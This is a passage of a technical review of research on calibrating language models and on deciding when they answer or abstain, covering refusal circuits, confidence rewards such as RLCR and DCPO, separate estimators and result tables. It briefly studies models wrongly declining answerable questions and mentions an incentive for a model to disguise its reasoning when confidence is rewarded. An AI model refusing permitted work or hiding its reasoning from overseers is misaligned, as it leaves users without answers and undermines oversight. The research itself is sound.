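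Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved that a large class of algorithms can't. In their version, the training strings are independent random draws from a distribution that gives every string in K some probability. They ask for two things as the training data grow:

- Consistency: the probability that the model can output anything outside K, or anything already in its training data, goes to zero.
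- Breadth: the probability that the model can output every unseen string in K goes to one.

If identification is impossible for a list of candidates, no algorithm in this class achieves both. An algorithm belongs to the class if a program can work out whether its trained model could ever output a given string, which is possible for all models that write one token at a time. In *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Charikar and Pabbaraju found a list for which no algorithm of any kind achieves both.

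In the example, a model with both properties would have to decide whether −6 is a possible output. If K is "from −5 up", including −6 is a mistake, and if K is all the integers, excluding it omits a valid output. The adversary can exploit this as in identification.

The theorem is relevant to objectives because a predictor of text needs breadth, since any valid string might come next, whereas a model that answers questions needs only one valid response. But the theorem's definitions are so strict that a model fails if it could output a single false string, however improbable, or if it misses a single true one. Unlike Kalai and Vempala's bound, it therefore gives no information about how often a model errs. Less demanding goals may be achievable. Kalavasis and colleagues cite later work by Kleinberg and Wei on an algorithm that eventually makes no mistakes and still covers a substantial fraction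 of K.

The conflict also disappears if the training data include false strings labelled as false. In the example, the algorithm can guess "all the integers" until someone tells it that, say, −9 is not in K. Only a few candidates then remain, and further examples show which is right. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that such negative examples make consistency and breadth compatible for every list of candidates. They see this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training. The result supports adding a different kind of training signal, which a single model can learn from.

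### What a model knows and whether it answers

If a model represents what it knows separately from its decision to answer, developers could train the decision without disturbing the knowledge. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes evidence of this separation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers found a circuit, a group of connected internal features, that is on by default and leads the model to say it has too little information to answer. When a question mentions someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. When the name is unknown, as with Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and the model declines.

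When the researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features and asked which sport Batkin plays, the model consistently answered chess. Something similar can happen without intervention when the model recognises a name but has little other information about the person. The name suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes up an answer. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

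*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding meaningful directions in a model's internal state, to find directions that indicate whether a base model recognises an entity such as an athlete or a film. Adjusting the same directions in the chat version could make it refuse questions about familiar entities or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. Pretraining therefore seems to have produced the recognition signal, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to refusal. This qualifies the claim that base models have no reason to check what they recognise.

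*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the choice between answering and abstaining in ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Its three benchmarks mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones have no definite answer, and others come with documents that lack the necessary information. Before the model wrote anything, the researchers took its score for the most probable token that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most probable token that would begin an abstention. A positive margin favors answering. The sign of the margin matched the model's behavior 97.6 percent of the time.

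The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions and distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models contained information about which questions they could answer. But the margin was still positive for 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

To find out why, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to every attention head and MLP sublayer, the components that make up each layer of the network. They trained the gates to find which components affect the decision to answer or abstain, and typically about 5 percent did. Components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated mistaken abstentions, but the models still answered many questions they should have declined even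 when the abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to make the decision from the activity of these components.

| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| The model's own margin | 69.2% |
| Network reading randomly chosen other components | 69.4% |
| HaMI, an existing detector that reads the model's full internal state | 79.2% |
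| Network reading the identified components | 81.4% |

The new network also cut the share of answerable questions wrongly declined from 32 to 13 percent and improved accuracy by about 7 points on two unfamiliar datasets. The models therefore left much of their information unused when making their own decisions, but HaMI's result shows that a developer can recover most of it without locating the circuit.

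However, knowing and deciding aren't completely separate. When the researchers removed the answer-promoting components, the models became more likely to answer and worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Those components evidently carry some of the knowledge as well as the push to answer. The order also differs from Anthropic's account, in which refusal comes first and recognition overrides it. The studies used different models, questions and methods, so both accounts may be right.

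Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, and wrong answers to answerable ones may be harder to catch. Yona and colleagues point out that tools for reading truth from a model's internal state generalise poorly, and that models sometimes give false answers with high internal confidence. They suspect that the information needed to separate truth from error is often missing, in which case a second objective can't extract it. Other researchers believe the information is there and that better tools will detect it.

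### The case for a single objective

The main theoretical objection to separating the objectives is the joint reward that Damani and colleagues designed. Under that reward, the same policy is best for both correctness and calibration, so two outputs can share one objective.

Ma and colleagues reply that such an objective is hard to optimise. Their proof concerns an overconfident model that tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Training that makes right answers more common also raises the model's average confidence, while calibration requires lowering it, so the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict.

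The proof compares confidence with a fixed accuracy, even though training raises accuracy. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in its right answers and 0.8 in its wrong ones, and half its answers are right. Its average confidence is 0.85, which is 0.35 above its accuracy. If accuracy rises to 60 percent, average confidence rises to 0.86, but the gap shrinks to 0.26. Calibration improves, though more slowly than it would if confidence fell.

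The experimental evidence is mixed. Damani and colleagues' joint reward barely reduced accuracy on the kinds of question used in training. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was 4.3 percent more accurate on five mathematics benchmarks when trained with separate rewards for reasoning and confidence than when trained with the joint reward. However, they still used both separate rewards to train a single model.

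Another objection is that a separate predictor can go out of date. Suppose it learns that a generator gets 60 percent of a certain kind of question right, and further training raises that to 80 percent. With a threshold of 75 percent, the system will still withhold all these answers, although it should now give them. The labels used in abstention training go out of date in the same way, as Yona and colleagues note. Joint training avoids this problem by updating the answers and the confidence together. A developer has to retest a separate predictor whenever the generator changes, and the same is true of a small readout attached to the generator.

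Two systems also take more computation to train and run than one, and how much more depends heavily on the design. A second large language model may roughly double the computation, and estimating confidence from agreement among samples multiplies it by the number of samples. Nguyen and colleagues' network needs far less, because its input is a few dozen numbers that the model has already computed.

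Grading answers may be the larger expense. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues that checking a claim about a historical figure, for example, takes a human expert or a model that searches the web, and that both are too slow and expensive to supply rewards at the scale of reinforcement learning. This argument favors Goodfire's own approach, which uses signals from inside the model. A joint reward for truth and calibration also needs graded answers, so the expense isn't specific to separating the objectives.

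Finally, some users want the predictive distribution itself. A novelist may want many plausible continuations of a scene, and someone forecasting how people will respond to an announcement needs the false and foolish responses as well as the sensible ones. Demski's post quotes an editor of the forum LessWrong who found base models essential for help with writing, because instruction-tuned ones reliably produced "obtuse corpo-speak". Yona and colleagues also exempt creative work from their standard. For these uses, prediction is the right objective throughout, and adding an objective aimed at truth would make the product worse. A developer who wants to serve both novelists and people with factual questions so has a reason to keep the base model available alongside the assistant, or to build one model that can switch between the two jobs.

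## How can the two objectives be separated, and does it work?

Researchers have separated the two objectives to different degrees. The mildest approach keeps a single model but rewards its answers and its stated confidence separately. The most thorough approach trains the model only to answer and uses a separate program to decide which answers to release.

### Two rewards in one model

Damani and colleagues' joint reward, RLCR, gives each whole response a single score. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly eight times, stating a confidence of 0.9 in seven responses and 0.2 in the eighth. The seven earn 0.99 points each and the eighth earns 0.36. GRPO compares each response with the group's average, so training makes every word of the low-scoring response less likely, including its correct reasoning.

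Ma and colleagues designed decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO) to prevent this. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. Training adjusts the reasoning and answer according to whether the answer is right, and the confidence according to how close it is to a target. Both adjustments still change the same parameters.

The target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the group's eight responses that are correct. If six of the eight are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for an incorrect one. The group average makes the target less noisy, while the response's own correctness encourages the model to tell its good solutions from its bad ones.

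The reward is the negative of the absolute distance between the confidence and the target. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence equals the chance of being right, but their proof assumes a proper scoring rule, and this reward isn't one. If 75 percent of the eight responses were right and the model couldn't tell them apart, it would earn the most reward by always stating 0.875. The best confidence would be 0.75 if the reward used squared distance, or if the target were only the group's share of correct responses. Yet in the experiments, using the group's share alone gave a worse ECE than the mixture (0.209 compared with 0.128), so other influences evidently mattered more.

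The experiments used Qwen3-8B, trained for about 120 steps on mathematics problems. These are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, confidence from token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness reward, confidence stated when asked | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

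Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's lower accuracy to the conflict between the gradients for accuracy and calibration. But asking the correctness-trained model to state its confidence lowered its accuracy by 3 points, and RLCR scored only 0.9 points below that. When they removed the separation from DCPO, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and the ECE doubled, which is better evidence for separating the objectives.

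### Teaching confidence before rewarding it

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model states. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models' responses to mathematics problems. Fewer than 5 percent of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the models gave the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

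This makes overconfidence hard to correct. If a model states confidence cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the reward pushes it towards that value with a strength of

πᵢ × (expected reward for stating cᵢ − average reward)

Suppose the model has a 40 percent chance of being right, but states 95 percent confidence 99 times out of 100 and 40 percent once. With a squared-error penalty, the push towards 40 percent is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.55², or about 0.003. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.076, about 25 times as strong. Che and colleagues used a similar factor to explain why a model that has stopped answering rarely starts again.

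Wang and colleagues therefore propose CalibSFT, which adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. The researchers replace the confidence in each response with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness, as in DCPO's target. Since 61 percent of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, they select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the new confidence from every response but learns the reasoning and answer only from correct ones, so it can learn to assign low confidence to its mistakes without learning to repeat them.

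Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics datasets and on eight others that mostly contain factual questions.

| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
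| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The largest improvement the paper highlights required both stages. On MinervaMath, a set of difficult quantitative problems, starting DCPO from the CalibSFT model instead of the original one reduced ECE from 29.05 to 8.83 percentage points.

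Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone almost halved the ECE but lowered AUROC from 65.7 to 61.2 percent. The model became less overconfident but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A developer who wanted to withhold a fixed share of answers would have done better using the original model's confidence. Adding reinforcement learning raised AUROC above its original level.

### An estimator with its own parameters

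Giving the confidence estimate its own parameters separates the two objectives more thoroughly, because training it then cannot change the answers. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. They had six open models answer questions, used a stronger language model to grade the answers, and trained an estimator to predict each grade from the question and answer. After training, the original model writes the answer and the estimator gives a probability that it is right.

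The best version was a copy of the answering model with a LoRA adapter. Kapoor and colleagues trained it on about 20,000 graded answers, but found that 1,000 worked almost as well. The average ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.11 when they added a penalty that kept the adapted model's predictions close to the original's.

To find out what the estimator learned, researchers replaced the answers in its training data with different, incorrect ones but kept the original grades. The estimator could then learn only which questions the model tended to get wrong. It still did about as well as a small network that read the model's unmodified internal state, but much worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. The estimator trained on the real answers therefore both recognizes difficult questions and judges the answers themselves.

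An estimator also doesn't have to be the model that wrote the answer. One built from Mistral 7B ranked LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2's own estimator did. But the approach requires separate sets of weights for answering and estimating, and Kapoor and colleagues hoped that a single model would eventually do both.

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoCal, a method that needs fewer resources because it reuses the thousands of graded responses that reinforcement learning already produces. The answering model trains only on correctness. A four-layer network learns, with a squared-error loss, to predict whether each response is right, using the answering model's internal state at the end of the response and the average of that state over the response.

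The network took about 15 seconds to train and adds 0.2 milliseconds to the 372 milliseconds needed to generate each response. On five mathematics tests with Qwen3-8B, it had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896. An identical network trained afterwards on the same number of new responses did slightly worse, at 0.120 and 0.872, and sampling those responses took another 14 hours. Ni and colleagues suggest that CoCal benefits from the mistakes the model makes early in training, which become rarer as it improves.

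Their results also bear on the objection that a separate predictor goes out of date. They trained networks on data from different stretches of the training run and tested them on the model at other points. ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119, and AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893. The networks worked less reliably on models trained with RLCR, whose internal states may differ more.

Ma and colleagues had been more pessimistic about estimators added after training. Theirs had an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of only 0.575, which they took as a sign that reinforcement learning distorts the model's internal representations. But their estimator used statistics about token probabilities, not the internal state. Ni and colleagues' network, also added after training, used the internal state and performed far better on the same five tests, so the choice of input probably explains much of the difference.

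CoCal requires access to the model's internal state, and it doesn't improve the confidence that the model states in its own words.

### Correcting the estimator group by group

An estimator can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on groups of answers that an observer could easily identify. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example from computer security questions. Among answers with an estimated confidence between 70 and 80 percent, 74.7 percent were right, which looks well calibrated. But only 50 percent were right when the model's written reasoning included several plausible answers, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest. The sample has fewer than 100 answers, but the difference between the two groups is large.

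Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Fedorova and colleagues use topics as groups, along with features of the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty or revises an earlier claim. Another language model labels these features. A program then looks for the group and confidence level with the largest value of

share of all responses × (confidence − accuracy)²

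The correction procedure searches for a group of responses whose confidence doesn't match their accuracy, changes their confidence to the observed accuracy, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. Suppose 5 percent of all responses belong to one group and have a confidence of 0.9, but only 60 percent of them are right. Changing their confidence to 0.6 lowers the Brier score by 0.05 × 0.3², or 0.0045, on the data used for the correction.

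Fedorova and colleagues applied this to answers from Qwen3-8B. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the Brier score on new questions was 0.233 before any correction, 0.137 after ordinary calibration without groups, 0.127 with topic groups, and 0.112 with both topic and reasoning groups. Ordinary calibration accounts for most of the improvement. Across four datasets, adding reasoning groups to topic groups reduced the Brier score by 4.5 to 15 percent.

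The method doesn't change the answering model and never uses the corrected confidence as a reward, so it gives the model no incentive to disguise its reasoning. But it requires graded answers similar to those the estimator will be used on. Each corrected estimator worked best on the dataset its corrections came from.

### Training only for answers

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* extends the separation to abstention. Its method, Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS), first uses GRPO to train a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. An estimator then scores each answer, and a program withholds answers that score below a threshold.

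To compare TAPS with models trained to abstain, the researchers adjusted its threshold until both answered the same share of questions. At a coverage of c, the error rate among the answers given is

r₀/c − G_ans − G_dis × (1 − c)/c

where r₀ is the starting model's error rate. G_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of declined questions that the starting model had got wrong.

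Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 25 questions, including 20 of those 40. Among the 75 it still answers, it corrects three more answers than it spoils, so it makes 17 errors, an error rate of 23 percent. If it had declined the same questions but left its other answers unchanged, it would have made 20 errors, a rate of 27 percent.

The researchers used this formula to study TruthRL. On average, the starting model had wrongly answered 84.3 percent of the questions that TruthRL declined. When a filter based on agreement among samples withheld the same number of the starting model's answers, 84.6 percent of the withheld answers were wrong. TruthRL therefore outperformed this filter because it gave better answers, not because it was better at choosing which questions to decline. However, a question still counts as correctly declined if the model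 learned the answer during training.

The next table gives error rates at equal coverage, averaged over three models and three factual datasets. The filter and TAPS both use a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether an answer is right.

| Method that sets the coverage | Its own error rate | Filter on the starting model | TAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
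| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO (Zeng and colleagues' method with adjustable rewards), but its results were close to TruthRL's. TAPS had the lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons with three versions of TruthRL that used different rewards for abstaining. It did 5 points better on Qwen3-8B and 0.3 points worse on the other two models.

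Training for accuracy sometimes damaged the model's own confidence signals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, token probabilities, self-assessment and agreement among samples often became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted after training was much less affected.

Comparing methods at the same coverage tests only how well confidence ranks the answers. It can't show whether answers released at a threshold of 75 percent are right at least 75 percent of the time. Terven and colleagues tested that kind of threshold when they compared their trained selector with reinforcement learning. They trained 12 copies of Qwen3-14B to answer or abstain, using four variants of reinforcement learning with three random seeds each. The results are averages over thresholds of 65 and 85 percent on TriviaQA. At each threshold t, a correct answer scores 1 − t and a mistake scores −t.

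| Method | Coverage | Wrong, among answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Filter on the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved on the original model's own decisions but did not match the simple filter. The ranking of its variants changed from seed to seed. The comparison is uneven because the filter learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run from 504, although each run took about three times as long.

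The method of comparing responses may also have limited what the models learned about the threshold. If every sampled response to a question is an answer rather than an abstention, raising the threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount. Their differences from the group's average stay the same, so the higher threshold has no effect on training.

### Where the studies disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about whether rewarding confidence in the same model harms accuracy. Three studies trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the DeepScaleR mathematics collection and reported these average accuracies on mathematics tests.

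| Study | Correctness reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| Ni and colleagues | 63.8% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% |

The choice of tests explains only part of this. Ma and colleagues and Ni and colleagues both gave equal weight to five tests. Four are competitions with 30 to 45 problems each, so a few problems can noticeably change the average. On the fifth, which has 500 problems, RLCR lowered the score by less than half a point in both studies. But the results also differ on the same competition. On the 40 problems of AMC 2023, RLCR lowered the score by about 1 point in Ma and colleagues' experiment and by 22 points in Ni and colleagues'.

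Details of the training and prompts therefore probably affect accuracy. Ni and colleagues also found that a correctness-trained model lost 3.6 points of accuracy when asked to state its confidence. With longer training, DCPO's accuracy in their experiment fell from 62.2 percent at step 80 to 58.8 percent at step 120. Wang and colleagues used a different training framework. Nobody has varied these details one at a time, but the results show that a joint reward doesn't always reduce accuracy. An estimator with its own parameters avoids the risk, because the answering model trains as it would without one.

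The studies also have conflicting results on which shared-model method is better calibrated. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE than RLCR in two studies and a higher ECE in Ni and colleagues' study. CoCal's advantage over RLCR within mathematics was also small, with an ECE of 0.096 compared with 0.105.

On unfamiliar subjects the gap was much wider. Ni and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained systems on five factual datasets, where RLCR had an ECE of 0.354, DCPO 0.483 and the best version of CoCal 0.104. But only 31 percent of the answers were right on average, and a system that gave every answer a confidence of 31 percent would have had an average ECE of about 0.12, only slightly worse than CoCal's. This version of CoCal also learned from targets that are too low on average, which helps its ECE when most answers are wrong. AUROC is a better guide here, and the other version of CoCal reached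 0.726, compared with 0.666 for RLCR and 0.624 for DCPO. Agreement among ten samples did slightly better, at 0.739, without any training in confidence.

Other studies of separate estimators found weaker transfer. In Kapoor and colleagues' experiments, a network that used the unmodified internal state transferred poorly from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, while one with a LoRA adapter transferred well. Ni and colleagues got better results, possibly because they had newer models or over ten times as much training data. Terven and colleagues' selector, calibrated on TriviaQA, ranked answers to the unfamiliar questions of NQ-Open better than the original confidence did (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.648). But its calibration didn't carry over. At a threshold of 85 percent, at most 15 percent of its answers should have been wrong, but 34 percent were. TAPS avoided this problem by fitting its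 probes to each dataset and comparing methods only at equal coverage.

Control over coverage depends more on whether the system produces a usable confidence value than on how many models it has. In Terven and colleagues' tests, raising the threshold from 65 to 85 percent cut the selector's coverage from about 41 to 21 percent, but changed the coverage of their best reinforcement learning variant by only 2 points. A program can also apply a threshold to the confidence stated by an RLCR or DCPO model, provided the values are spread out. In Ni and colleagues' test on AMC 2024, more than 99 percent of RLCR's responses had a confidence in either the lowest or the highest tenth of the scale, so most changes to the threshold would have had almost no effect. CalibSFT reduces this bunching without adding a second model. Adding a filter to a model that has learned to abstain helps less, because the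 filter can withhold more answers but can't supply the ones the model declined to give.
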